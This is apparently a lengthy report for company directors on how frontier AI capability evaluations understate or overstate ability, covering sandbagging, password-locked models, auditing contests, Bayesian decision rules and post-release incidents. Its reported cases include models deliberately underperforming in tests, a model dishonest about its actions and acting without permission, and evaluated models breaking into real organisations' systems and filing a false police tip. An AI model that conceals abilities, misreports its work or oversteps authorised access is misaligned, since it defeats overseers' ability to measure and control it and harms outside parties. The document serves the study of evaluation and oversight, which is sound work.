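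Ansari and colleagues checked six physics benchmarks more systematically, with faculty and graduate researchers reviewing questions from their own subfields. After the review, GPT-5.6 Sol's average score rose from 47% to 79% on the physics part of Humanity's Last Exam and from 61% to 87% on a condensed matter benchmark. Some of the benchmarks' errors were simple, such as an automatic grader giving no credit for a rope tension of P/(3√6) because the answer key had the equivalent √6P/18. The reviewers examined 152 apparent failures in the three benchmarks drawn from public sources and attributed four to mistakes by the model.

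These corrected scores are probably a little too high. On four of the six benchmarks, the reviewers checked only questions on which every attempt had been marked wrong and dropped the flawed ones, which cut the physics part of Humanity's Last Exam from 202 questions to 116. They would have missed any wrong answer that happened to match a faulty key. But this bias can't explain gaps of 30 points or more. On CritPt, the set of research-level challenges, the published score was 32%. The reviewers got 83% on 56 of the 70 challenges before repairing any questions, by deriving their own reference answers and using a different marking procedure.

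A dangerous-capability test could have the same problem, and fewer outsiders would be able to notice it. Companies understandably keep questions about weapons or unpatched software flaws secret, so the experts who wrote the answer key may be the only people who ever check it.

### Tests that have become too easy

When a model solves nearly every problem in a test, the result shows only that its ability is at least as high as the test can measure. A later, much stronger model will get about the same score. Directors who compare the two scores could easily conclude that little has changed.

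The longest task in AISI's suite of narrow cyber tasks takes a person 12 hours. In AISI's tests, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 succeeded nearly every time on the suite's longest tasks, even with a small budget of 2.5 million tokens, so AISI could not determine how much more they could do.

METR (2026), an independent evaluator of AI models, has about 230 tasks for estimating time horizons, none of which takes a person more than 30 hours. In March 2026 it estimated that Mythos Preview had a time horizon of at least 16 hours at a 50% success rate, with an interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. This is at the upper end of what the tasks can measure. Anthropic's own tests suggest that the true figure was higher. According to *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, the company reported that the model had completed two out of three AI research tasks that would each take a human expert more than 40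 hours, although three tasks are too few to estimate its time horizon precisely.

Time horizons are rough even well inside the range. In January, METR (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.5 a time horizon of 4 hours and 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. METR also found that other reasonable choices of statistical curve would lower the 50% time horizons of recent models by up to 35% and raise the 80% time horizons by as much as 100%. A director who sees a single number of hours should ask what the interval is and whether the test had enough tasks that were difficult for the model.

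Longer tasks are the obvious remedy, but they are slow to make. Calibrating a 40-hour task requires a skilled person, and preferably several, to spend about a week doing it. Models have been improving faster than people have been making and calibrating such tasks, and METR now describes the abilities relevant to AI research as "getting harder to measure".

### Models that recognise a test or underperform in it

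The causes so far are all faults in the test. A model may also recognise that it is being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness, and behave differently as a result. Sandbagging is when a model conceals what it can do, for whatever reason. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black et al., 2025) cites experiments in which advanced models recognised evaluations, behaved differently in them, or lowered their performance to the level of a weaker system.

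A model can underperform on tests without planning to. Taylor and colleagues note that shallow training meant to remove a dangerous ability may only hide it, and that training a model not to refuse may lead it to give poor answers instead. Someone could also deliberately train a model to pass safety tests.

It is hard to say how much strategic underperformance lowers the scores of ordinary models, because a tester would need to know a model's true ability to measure the shortfall. In practice, the best evidence comes from reading the model's written reasoning. When METR tested GPT-5 before its release in 2025, it used another AI model to look through this reasoning and asked OpenAI to complete a checklist of assurances about the model and the test. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) concludes that GPT-5 was probably not underperforming strategically. That seems reasonable, but it depends on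 the reasoning being informative and OpenAI's answers being correct.

### Experiments with hidden abilities

Researchers can create a case where a model's true score is known by hiding an ability themselves. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) trained models to show certain abilities only when the prompt contained a password. They could then measure an ability with the password and check how much of it they could recover without it. They found that further training on a few good demonstrations of the task was often enough to recover the ability completely, and sometimes also released abilities locked with a different password. But they warned that this may fail where nobody can supply good demonstrations, for example because the model is better at the task than any person.

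Taylor and colleagues, from AISI, the research organisation FAR.AI and Anthropic, turned this into a contest. One team prepared five models. Two of them performed worse than they could on certain tests, and three were ordinary models, some with odd habits added to make them look suspicious. A second team of three or four people had to work out which models were underperforming.

At first the second team could not train the models. It spent up to 160 working hours reading transcripts, trying different prompts and examining the models' internal activity, and then classified only one of the five models correctly. It was suspicious of all three ordinary models. It was confident that only one of the five was fit to deploy, but that model was actually hiding abilities on many of the tests. One of the ordinary models was a small model that the first team had padded to look larger. The second team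 put the chance that it was sandbagging at 95%, because the model performed worse than the team expected for its apparent size.

In the next round the team could train the models, and it got two out of five right. Training on a single correct solution to a test question brought out the full hidden ability of the model that the team had trusted. The team ran out of time to try this on the other sandbagging model for the relevant test, but later analysis showed that it would have raised that model's score by about 35 points. Several other methods did badly:

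- Prompting raised the scores of some ordinary models as much as those of the sandbagging ones.
- Training the models not to refuse recovered nothing.
- Training on one kind of task did not reliably release an ability that the model was hiding on another.
- Readings of internal activity gave a correct warning about one model, but also false alarms, and the team didn't trust them enough to act on them.

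These failures are less discouraging for a safety decision than they look, because the contest was about detecting concealment, which is harder than measuring ability. Training also raised the scores of ordinary models, by 10 points in one case, which misled the team. A board deciding on safeguards mostly needs to know the higher score, whether or not the model was hiding anything. On tic-tac-toe, however, training lifted most models to nearly 100% because the opponent always made the same moves and the models could repeat the winning game. A company would be wrong to report this memorisation as a newly discovered ability.

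In later experiments, recovery looks more dependent on the method. *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (2026) reports that altering a model's internal processing succeeded on eleven password-locked models of different sizes and did about as well as further training. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) compares more methods and finds that their results agree much less. The table shows the accuracy each method achieved on two versions of the same Mistral model. The researchers had locked an ability behind a password in one version and suppressed it in the other with a different training technique called circuit breaking.

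| Method of recovery | Password-locked | Circuit-broken |
|---|---|---|
| Five worked examples in the prompt | 58% | 27% |
| Writing the start of the model's answer | 57% | 61% |
| Adding random noise to the model | 16% | 0% |
| Further training of the whole model | 28% | 58% |
| The study's own method | 52% | 57% |

Random noise had seemed promising in *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models* (2024), but here it was close to useless. Further training, which had worked well in experiments by Greenblatt and colleagues and by Taylor and colleagues, recovered little from the password-locked model, and its results varied widely between trials. Giving the model five worked examples produced roughly the opposite pattern. Writing the start of the answer worked on both these versions but poorly on a circuit-broken version of a related model. A company that tried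 only one method could have badly misjudged any of these models, and would not have known in advance which method to try.

All these models are artificial. Taylor and colleagues think that the abilities of password-locked models may be easier to recover than those of a model that underperforms because of its own goals or reasoning, and that such a model might resist the attempt. But a model that has to reason its way to underperforming may leave traces in what it writes, unlike models trained directly to underperform. Taylor and colleagues had ten models and one team of testers, so they did not try to estimate how often their methods would work in general.

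### Estimating the gap

A company can start investigating its elicitation gap by reading the transcripts of its existing test failures. Reviewers separate refusals, exhausted budgets, broken tools and marking errors from cases where the model had a fair chance and answered wrongly. Only the latter are much evidence that the model lacks the ability. If they make up a small share of the failures, the score is a very poor measure of what the model can do.

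Next, the company can raise the budget until the score stops improving. McFadyen and colleagues measure how fast a score is still rising at the largest budget B:

growth = (score at B − score at B/2) / log₁₀ 2

The result is in percentage points per tenfold increase in budget. If a model scores 40% with 25 million tokens and 43% with 50 million, growth is about 10 points, and the test has stopped too early. McFadyen and colleagues treat growth below 1 point as nearly flat. On AISI's cyber tasks, all ten models they examined were still above that level at 50 million tokens. AISI is trying to define "minimum informative budgets", at which the range of tasks a model can solve has stopped growing. It is also trying to predict the results of large-budget runs from smaller ones, which would help companies a great deal, but it is not yet known whether this can be done.

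The company can then give the same model to a second team, ideally one that had no part in the first test, and let that team change the prompts and tools and train the model on a few good solutions. The routine test understates the model's ability by at least the difference between the second team's best valid result and the routine result. If the model scores 20% on the routine test and 55% with the second team, the gap is at least 35 percentage points. AISI's *Science of Evaluations* series includes a structured protocol for experiments of this kind.

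Few companies will do all this for every test of every model. They might instead study the gap closely on a few tasks and add an allowance to their other results. That is better than adding nothing, provided they keep measuring the gap. If newer models gain more from extra effort, an allowance based on last year's model is likely to be too small.

A company could use password-locked models to check its testers. It could hide known abilities in copies of its own model, give the copies to the evaluation team without the passwords, and count how many abilities the team finds. This would give a rough estimate of the team's detection rate, the probability that a test finds a capability if the model has it. Even a team that finds all ten of ten hidden abilities could, at the upper 95% bound, be missing about a quarter of such abilities. The estimate also covers only abilities hidden in the way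 the company chose, and the Mistral results show how much the method of hiding can matter.

None of this can prove that the elicitation gap is closed, because the gap depends on what the model could do with better effort, and a company observes only the efforts it has made. A flat curve shows only that more tokens don't help with the tools used, and a second team's failure shows only that this team didn't find a better approach in the time it had. Barnett and Thiergart add that a model partly competent at the separate steps of a dangerous task might pick up the skills it lacks from information it receives while working, so even accurate low scores on the steps would not prove that it can't do the whole task.

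Tests are even more likely to understate abilities that exceed those of people. The most reliable way to bring out a hidden ability has been to train the model on correct examples, which requires someone who can supply them. Barnett and Thiergart consider a model that could discover kinds of software flaw unknown to any human expert. The company's tests and training examples would cover only known kinds, and the model could do badly on all of them while its more dangerous ability went unmeasured.

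## How far a reassuring result should reassure, and what a board can decide on it

A negative result from a capability evaluation should make directors less worried, even if the test was poor. How much less depends on how likely the ability seemed before the test and on the test's detection rate. "Not detected" does not mean "absent", because a weak test will often miss an ability the model has.

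### What a negative result is worth

In a hypothetical case, a company's experts estimate a 30% chance that a new model can carry out a serious cyberattack on its own. The company then runs a test that detects this ability 60% of the time when a model has it and never gives a false alarm. The test finds no sign of the ability.

Of 1,000 models in the same position, about 300 would have the ability, and the test would find it in 180 of them and miss it in 120. The 700 models without the ability would also test negative. Of the 820 negative results, 120, or about 15%, would come from models that have the ability. With a detection rate of 90%, the test would miss only 30 of the 300, and this share would fall to 30 in 730, or about 4%.

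Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability when new evidence arrives, gives the same answers. The chance that the model has the ability after a negative result equals the chance that it has the ability and the test misses it, divided by the chance of a negative result for any reason. If p is the chance before the test and d is the detection rate:

P(ability | nothing found) = p(1 − d) / [p(1 − d) + (1 − p)]

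For the weaker test this is 0.3 × 0.4 / (0.3 × 0.4 + 0.7), or 0.146. The table gives the result for other starting points.

| Chance before the test | After a negative result, d = 30% | d = 60% | d = 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 7% | 4% | 1% |
| 30% | 23% | 15% | 4% |
| 50% | 41% | 29% | 9% |

If a team starts from a 10% chance that the model is unsafe, a reassuring result on a weak test leaves about the same probability as one on a strong test that starts from 30%. A team that already expects the model to be safe can therefore reach a comforting figure with a poor test, so directors should also ask where the starting figure came from.

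A second test helps only if it can catch what the first one missed. If two tests each have a detection rate of 60% and their misses are independent, two negative results lower the chance that the model has the capability from 30% to about 6%. If both tests fail for the same reason, such as a missing tool, the second adds nothing and the chance stays at about 15%, where the first negative result left it.

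### From a probability to a decision

Suppose that holding the model back would cost $50 million in lost revenue (C), and that releasing it without safeguards would cause $1 billion of damage (L) if it has the ability. If P is the probability that it has the ability, the expected cost of release is P × L. The board should therefore hold the model back when P × L is greater than C, which is when P is greater than C/L, or 5% in this example.

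With the test that has a 60% detection rate, the expected cost of release is about $146 million, and the board should hold the model. With the 90% test, the expected cost is about $41 million, and the board should release it. The board paper could contain the same sentence in both cases, that the test did not find the ability, so directors who don't know the detection rate can't tell which decision the result supports.

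In this example the board's decision changes at a detection rate of about 88%, so it doesn't need an exact figure. It can ask the evaluation team whether the true rate is probably above or below 88%, and why.

L is the hardest figure to set. Most of the damage from a cyberattack or a biological weapon would fall on people outside the company, so a board that counts only the company's own losses will set the required detection rate too low. If the damage to everyone were $10 billion, C/L would fall to 0.5% and the test would need a detection rate of nearly 99%. The rule also relies on averages, which are a poor guide to irreversible damage.

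*The AI Evaluability Gap* (Srivastava and Sah, 2026) proposes a similar rule for organisations that use AI. An organisation should act only if its confidence that the evidence justifies the action exceeds a threshold, which depends on how much is at stake and how much worse one kind of error would be than the other. If confidence falls short, the organisation can gather more evidence, defer the decision or add controls. In the paper's example, two hospitals use the same diagnostic system and both report 94% accuracy. One introduced the system through a randomised rollout and logs every case in which a doctor overrules it, while the other has only the accuracy figure. Only the first hospital can defend keeping the system.

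Srivastava and Sah do not say how high the threshold should be, but they insist that the organisation set it in advance. That seems particularly wise for a board, which could easily lower its estimate of the damage once a launch date is close and the test has found nothing.

### Where a detection rate could come from

The most direct way to estimate the evaluation team's detection rate is to test the team on password-locked copies of the model, but a small experiment supports only a weak claim. A team that finds ten hidden abilities out of ten could still have a detection rate as low as 74%. In the invented case, that rate would leave a 10% chance that the model has the ability, double the 5% bar. To show with 95% confidence that its rate is at least 88%, the team would have to find 23 out of 23. To show the 99% needed if the damage were $10 billion, it would have to find about 250 out of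 250.

A company can also check its own record by listing the abilities that people eventually found in its older models and counting how many its tests had caught before release. OpenAI has done something comparable for behaviour. It predicted how its GPT-5-series models would behave after launch, with a median error of a factor of 1.5 (AI Brief, 2026). Predicting how often a model does something is easier than detecting whether it can do it at all, because common behaviour shows up quickly in ordinary use. A record of abilities would also make the tests look better than they are, because it leaves out any ability that nobody has found yet.

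Finally, the company can ask experts for an estimate. Srivastava and Sah mention structured methods that score experts on questions with known answers. Using one of these methods is better than asking the head of evaluations for a number.

None of this will produce a precise figure. An honest evaluation team might put the detection rate for a serious cyber ability between 60% and 90%, which in the invented case means a 4% to 15% chance that the model has the ability. Because the bar of 5% falls inside that range, the calculation can't settle the decision, but it does show the directors that they are deciding under real uncertainty.

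### Tests that overstate ability

The example has so far assumed that the test gives no false alarms. If it wrongly reported the ability in 10% of the models that lack it, a negative result would be almost as reassuring, leaving a 16% chance that the model has the ability instead of 15%. A positive result would be much less conclusive, because with a detection rate of 60% there would be a 28% chance that the model lacks the ability, instead of none.

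Barnett and Thiergart point out that even when a model really has completed a task, it is not clear how well the ability carries over to another setting. If a model answers 60% of a set of cybersecurity questions correctly, it will probably do about as well on other questions from the same set, but its score may not predict how well it would carry out real attacks, which are not drawn from that set.

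Contamination can also inflate scores. People post benchmark questions and answers online, and developers collect training data from the internet, so a model may remember answers it could not have worked out. If 40% of the questions had leaked and a model got all of those right but only half of the rest, it would score 70% when its real ability was closer to 50%. The usual remedy is to use new, unpublished questions. Companies keep their most sensitive tests secret, so contamination probably affects those less than it does public benchmarks.

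Automatic graders can also count failures as successes. When Riegler and colleagues tried to get harmful content out of two older models, a language model graded the responses and scored 40% of the attempts on Claude Sonnet 4 as successes. One of the researchers read those 90 responses and found no usable harmful content. The grader had often counted refusals as successes when they followed the format the attacker had asked for. For GPT-4o, the same researcher confirmed 103 of 137 apparent successes, so the grader's errors also distorted the comparison between the two models. One person's judgement could be wrong, but two other graders using a published scale also put Claude's rate far below 40%, at 5% and 12%. This experiment tested safeguards, but an automatic grader could make the same mistake in a company's capability evaluations.

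Overstated results can do harm. In June 2026 the US government used export controls to suspend foreign nationals' access to two of Anthropic's models, and Anthropic disabled them for all customers to comply. As Riegler and colleagues recount, Anthropic understood the reason to be a method of getting round the safeguards, essentially by asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. Anthropic said that the flaws were simple and that other public models could find them too. The government lifted the order on 30 June, after its own researchers had tested the safeguards. Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing the finding down, but there was no agreed way to measure how much the method added to what attackers could already do.

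A board that has held back a model because of a false alarm may also take the next warning less seriously, and C does not include that harm.

### A trial with 153 novices

The best evidence on how far test results carry over to dangerous laboratory work comes from *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). Language models had been outperforming experts on written tests of biological knowledge and troubleshooting, and Hong and colleagues tested whether the models would also help beginners do the physical work.

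The researchers recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with very little laboratory experience, and randomly assigned them to two groups. One group of 76 could use the internet but no AI. The other 77 could also use the leading models of mid-2025, without the classifiers that normally block dangerous requests. Over eight weeks the participants worked alone, without protocols or teachers, on five tasks that together represent the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The staff who judged the results did not know who had used AI.

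The main measure was whether people completed the three core tasks. In the group with AI, 4 of 77 people did (5.2%), against 5 of 76 in the other group (6.6%), a difference well within chance. The group with AI did somewhat better at growing cells (69% succeeded, against 55%), though this could also be chance, and finished that task about six days sooner. It was also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked. A later analysis that pooled all the tasks estimated that AI multiplied the success rate on a typical task by about 1.4, with a range from 0.74, which would mean AI lowered the rate, to 2.62.

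This is good evidence that the written tests had exaggerated how much those models would help a beginner. In the cloning task, the models often gave participants incorrect genetic sequences and reagents, and the participants didn't know enough to notice. Both groups rated YouTube as the most helpful resource.

The trial's main result is weak evidence that AI gives no help, because so few people in either group completed the core tasks. Hong and colleagues calculate that the trial's statistical power, its chance of detecting an effect of a given size, was only about 36% for a doubling of the odds of completion. Suppose a director had thought before the trial that there was a 30% chance that AI doubled the odds and a 70% chance that it had no effect. By Bayes' rule, the main result would lower the 30% only to about 22%. The trial is more informative about very large effects, which the pooled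 estimate makes unlikely.

Other limits matter more for a board deciding now. The models tested are well over a year old. Participants had four hours of training in using AI, and 40% of those with access to it never showed a model a picture of their work. The researchers supplied the equipment and materials, simplified some of the tasks, and did not ask anyone to carry out the whole process. They warn against using the result as an estimate of the worst the most advanced models could do. The result also doesn't show how much AI would help a trained biologist, who could spot the models' mistakes.

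The trial is also a useful check on expert judgement. Specialists and experienced forecasters had predicted that AI would more than double the share of participants who finished, from 12% in the internet group to 27% in the AI group. Both figures were too high. A company that bases its detection rate on expert opinion alone should assume that the rate could be wrong by a similar margin.

### Margins, safeguards, stages and delay

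Besides releasing the model freely or holding it back, a board can act on a lower score than the threshold requires, add safeguards before anyone has shown they are necessary, release the model in stages, or wait for a better test.

A safety margin means treating a model as dangerous before it reaches the threshold. If a company thinks serious harm becomes possible at a score of 60, and that its routine tests understate ability by up to 20 points, it can act at 40. Companies also use margins to cover the time between tests, by watching for milder abilities they expect to appear before the dangerous ones. Barnett and Thiergart point out that the early policies of Anthropic and Google DeepMind relied on this idea openly, and OpenAI's did so implicitly.

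They consider these margins poorly supported. The milder ability and the dangerous one might appear together, or a new technique might raise both at once. The jump in GPT-4 Turbo's score on buffer overflows would have exceeded any margin a company was likely to choose. A margin is easy to apply and better than none, but its size should be based on measured elicitation gaps instead of a round number.

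Safeguards reduce the damage if the model turns out to have the ability. Suppose that in the invented case they cost $10 million to build and run and prevent 80% of the damage. The table shows the expected cost of each option in millions of dollars. In the last row, the company waits for a second, independent test with a detection rate of 90% and releases the model only if that test also finds nothing.

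| Option | First test had d = 60% | First test had d = 90% |
|---|---|---|
| Release without safeguards | 146 | 41 |
| Hold back | 50 | 50 |
| Release with safeguards | 39 | 18 |
| Wait for a better test, then decide | 21, plus the cost of waiting | 6, plus the cost of waiting |

In both columns, releasing the model with safeguards is better than releasing it without them or holding it back, so a board can worry less about the exact detection rate if the company has good safeguards. This depends heavily on the safeguards preventing 80% of the damage. If they prevented only half, holding the model back would again be the better choice after the weaker test. The company has to test its safeguards too, and those tests can also miss things. Safeguards against misuse also do little if someone steals the model's weights, and they block some customers' legitimate requests.

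OpenAI's experience with its Astra model shows why it helps to start work on safeguards early. The company first announced that Astra might reach its Critical level for cybersecurity. After gathering more evidence, it concluded on 1 September 2026 that Astra did reach that level, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*. With the right tools and access, the model can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them, without a person guiding each step. A company that began work on safeguards only after the second announcement would have lost the time between the two.

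A staged release gives the model to a small group first, which limits the damage and provides evidence that no test could. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that the company saw failures its tests had not captured during limited internal use of a model built for long tasks. OpenAI paused access, built new tests and monitoring, and then let some staff use the model again. A government may also ask for a staged release. *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* (Stan, 2026) reports that in June 2026 the Trump administration asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 gradually and approve access customer by customer.

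Releasing a model in stages works best for finding problems that turn up in ordinary use. It is less likely to reveal what a determined attacker could do, because the first customers are usually trusted organisations with no reason to try. If a few weeks pass without incident, the board still doesn't know how likely these customers' use was to reveal a problem if there was one.

Delaying release is worth the money if the company uses the time to learn something that could change the board's decision. In the invented case, after the weaker test, waiting for the 90% test is better than even a release with safeguards, as long as the wait costs less than about $18 million. A second test with a detection rate of only 60% would be worthless, because the board would hold the model whatever the test found. Even if it found nothing, the remaining chance of about 6% would still be above the bar.

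Boards can combine these measures, as companies already do to some extent. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* describes isolated environments during research, both alignment tests and close monitoring during internal use, and protection against misuse once customers have the model.

### The decision on GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI's decision in September 2026 not to release GPT-6.1 Astra is the clearest recent case of a developer holding back a model it had planned to launch, but the reason was the model's behaviour. Zeff (2026), in *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*, reported for The Wall Street Journal that the model was better than earlier ones at finishing difficult tasks without help, but did worse than its predecessor on alignment tests, which measure how well a model sticks to what people want from it. It was not always honest with users about what it had done,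 went ahead without asking permission, and sometimes turned to outside tools even when that might be unsafe.

Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said in a statement that the company's new Astra model "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorization" (Parks, 2026, *OpenAI scraps release of new 'Astra' model over safety concerns*). Jain also said that a model that always stays within its instructions may give up too easily when a task gets difficult (Kobie, 2026, *OpenAI won't release next Astra model over safety worries*).

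This decision was easier than the one in the invented case because the testers had seen the bad behaviour, so nobody had to judge how much to trust a test that had found nothing. There had also been recent incidents outside the laboratory. Beaumont reported that OpenAI had just disclosed that its agents had entered government websites without authorisation. Earlier the same month, OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra with stronger safeguards despite rating it Critical for cybersecurity, but poor alignment results prevented the next release.

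The board's role in the decision is unclear. Beaumont's report for the Associated Press attributes the decision to the company and the concerns to its researchers, and does not mention the directors. The Safety and Security Committee, which can halt a release, may have insisted on the decision, approved management's proposal, or only been told about it. If it was only told, that did little harm here, because management had already chosen the cautious course. The committee's role would matter much more if management wanted to release a model because a test had found nothing.

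## Capabilities and gaps discovered after release

People usually learn to do more with a model after its release, even if the developer doesn't change it. They find better prompts, connect it to better tools and use more computing power on each task. A capability evaluation that was accurate at release can be out of date a few months later, and the directors who approved the release may not find out unless someone repeats the evaluation.

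### How an unchanged model comes to do more

In 2022, Kojima, Gu and colleagues reported in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners* that a model OpenAI already offered to customers solved far more arithmetic word problems when they added "Let's think step by step" to the questions. Its accuracy rose from 17.7% to 78.7% on one set of problems and from 10.4% to 40.7% on a harder set. The added sentence got the model to write out intermediate steps and build on them instead of giving an answer at once. Once the paper was public, anyone could use the technique.

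In 2024, giving models tools raised their scores on CyberSecEval 2, a benchmark that includes buffer overflow tests. About two months after the benchmark's release, Google's Project Naptime published much higher scores for GPT-4 Turbo. Naptime gave the models roughly what a human researcher would have, including a code browser, a debugger and a way to run Python scripts. On a second group of tests, which covered more complicated memory errors, the best score rose from 24% to 76%.

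Google's later system Big Sleep also combined a language model with such tools. It became the first agent of its kind to discover a previously unknown flaw, according to Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026) in *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model capability gains*. They divide such improvements by source. People can let the model do more computing on each task, build a better system around it, or give it something its developer never had, such as classified data on pathogens or a government's collection of undisclosed software flaws. A company can't easily test for the last kind because it would need the same secrets.

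More recent examples show how few resources it can take to improve a model after release. In 2025, researchers found a new way to use extra computing, called recursive self-aggregation, in which a model writes many candidate answers and repeatedly combines groups of them into better ones. With it, Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, a small Chinese model that anyone can download, performed about as well as larger reasoning models such as OpenAI's o3-mini. That autumn, a group sponsored by the Chinese state built a complex system around Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, and used it for cyberespionage. Nobody has published a measurement of how much the system added to what Claude could do alone, so the episode is weaker evidence about the size of the gain, but it does show that determined attackers will build such systems around a released model.

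Anthropic reports that, in its own tests, Claude Sonnet 3.5 could not complete a simulation of the break-in at the credit bureau Equifax in any of five trials unless it had specialised hacking tools. Later models completed it without them. If this pattern holds, a board that learns what an old model can do with the best available tools also gets early warning of what a new model may do unaided.

The number of people trying matters too. Suppose each person who looks for an obscure method of drawing out a dangerous ability has a 1 in 10,000 chance of finding it. A team of 20 testers would have a 0.2% chance. If 50,000 people look for it after release, the chance that at least one succeeds is over 99%, and that person can tell everyone else.

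Most of this activity doesn't matter for safety. Goemans and colleagues accept that most systems built on leading models don't meaningfully extend what those models can do, and that better base models may remain the main source of progress. Simple additions also tend to help less as models improve, while elaborate systems may help more, so past gains are a poor guide to future ones. Directors need to hear about the few methods that make a model better at something dangerous, not every product that customers build.

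A board's options for responding to a capability discovered after release depend on how the company released the model. If customers reach the model through the company's own servers, the company can tighten filters, restrict tools or withdraw it. If people have downloaded the weights, the company can do none of these things, so it has to make a larger allowance for later gains in capability before release.

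### Contractor traffic without filters

A board can also find out late about the company's own operations. In two recent cases at Anthropic, one discovery concerned a safeguard and the other concerned the conditions of the company's tests. Neither showed that a model had an ability the company had missed.

Anthropic runs filters that block requests for help with biological weapons, and first released models with these safeguards in May 2025. From then until April 2026, the filters did not run on any traffic from the platforms where contractors rate and test its models, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026). About 50,000 people had access and generated roughly 133 million exchanges. A setting meant only for internal use had switched off both the filters and the logging, so no one was alerted.

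Outside vendors had vetted these contractors. Anthropic acknowledges that before April 2026 someone who wanted such a weapon could probably have got a job with a vendor. It later used Claude Sonnet 5 to check everything people had typed during the period, which flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Anthropic's own teams had produced 757 of them, and most of the others came from people whose job was to attack the model. Staff read the remaining 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse, though a handful could have had both harmless and harmful purposes.

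So the gap probably did little damage, but it made Anthropic's February 2026 risk report wrong. That report came out about nine months into the gap, had not considered the contractor platforms as a source of risk, and rated the risk very low. In August, Anthropic raised that rating to low. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary for security specialists, places the correction in the category of chemical and biological weapons that already exist. A director who read the February report carefully would have believed that the filters covered everyone they were supposed to cover.

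### Unintended internet access

Some of Anthropic's cybersecurity tests ask a model to break into a fictional company's computers and retrieve a hidden piece of text. In July 2026 Anthropic discovered that several of these tests, built by an outside partner, were connected to the internet, although the instructions told the model they were not. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that Anthropic's models had broken into the systems of three real organisations. In the most elaborate incident, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 real systems downloaded and ran, then used passwords from one of them to get into a security company's infrastructure.

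Anthropic reviewed its test runs only because OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in on 21 July. It began on 23 July, went through 141,006 runs, and had found all three incidents by 24 July. The two organisations it managed to reach had not noticed anything.

The first review missed some transcripts. In August, while collecting material for METR, Anthropic came across further runs with internet access and found a fourth incident, from January. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others as severe. Anthropic (2026) disclosed the fourth incident on 9 September and also changed its explanation of the first three. In July it had called them closer to operational failures, because the models had believed they were in a simulation. After more thorough study, it concluded that the models had read the evidence in a biased way and acted recklessly.

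A month later, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described less severe cases, some of them on US government websites. In one, the company had told Claude Haiku 4.5 to make up and perform tasks on randomly chosen webpages, and the model submitted a false tip about an unsolved murder. Anthropic had meant the model to have internet access, but not to submit the tip. According to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the police website had marked the tip as spam, so the police didn't know about it until Anthropic told them.

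| What happened | When it happened | When Anthropic found it | When the public heard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contractor traffic ran without biological-weapons filters | May 2025 to April 2026 | Probably April 2026, when the gap ended | 14 August 2026 |
| Incident with an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | January 2026 | August 2026 | 9 September 2026 |
| Three incidents with later models | From April 2026 | 24 July 2026 | 30 July 2026 |
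| False murder tip | 18 July 2026 | 28 September 2026 | 9 October 2026 |

Most of the delay in each row came before anyone at Anthropic knew about the problem. Anthropic published the three July incidents within a week of finding them. The filter gap lasted eleven months and was disclosed about four months after it ended. The dates when the directors heard about any of these are not public, but a rule that managers must tell the board at once could have shortened only the delay after discovery.

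### What directors could have learned by asking

At any time during those eleven months, a director could have asked which people used the company's models without going through the filters. The company would have sincerely answered "nobody outside the company, as far as we know", which was wrong. A better question would have been how many alarms each group of users had set off in the past month. Some contractors were deliberately trying to get harmful answers out of the models, so a total of zero for their group should have looked very odd. An engineer could also have compared the number of exchanges on each platform with the number the filters had checked. Neither requires knowledge of biology, and a director could understand the results in a minute.

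The internet connection was harder to find by reading documents because the instructions wrongly said there was no internet access. Both Anthropic and its partner believed this. Only testing the connection or searching through what the models had done could have corrected the error.

Still, before anyone had found an incident, a director could have asked what would stop or reveal a problem if a test environment turned out not to be sealed. Anthropic concedes in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had largely relied on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the environment. It had monitored some high-risk evaluations as they ran, but it generally ran automated reviews on only a sample of transcripts afterwards. Staff could have told the board this in the spring, because the answer depended only on how the tests worked, and the weakness would have been plain.

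In the July review, Anthropic had a first answer within two days of somebody asking whether its models had done what OpenAI's had done. Had a director prompted the same search in May, it might have turned up the April activity nearly three months earlier. OpenAI's disclosure made the question obvious, though, and a board can't order a search for every failure it can imagine. But whenever another developer reports a serious failure, a board can ask whether the same thing has happened at its own company.

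A board should next ask what the search left out. In a follow-up letter to Anthropic, the office of US Representative Casar listed questions it thought the company had not fully answered. It asked which period, models and types of evaluation the 141,006 runs covered, whether anyone had warned the company beforehand, and whether Anthropic could confirm that there were only three incidents. There was in fact a fourth incident, and a board that had asked about coverage in July might have sent the reviewers back to the missing transcripts sooner.

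### Feedback after release

Good questions depend on who happens to be in the room, so a board also needs some information to arrive without anyone asking.

Incident reports should give the dates when the problem began, when staff found it and when the board heard, as the table above does for the public. If problems consistently take longer to find than to report to the board, the company should spend more on looking for them. Each report should also set a date for a second version, since early explanations are often wrong. In September, Anthropic wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about its models' beliefs based on the models' own statements about them. Directors who had closed the matter after the July account would have seen the incident mainly as a faulty connection.

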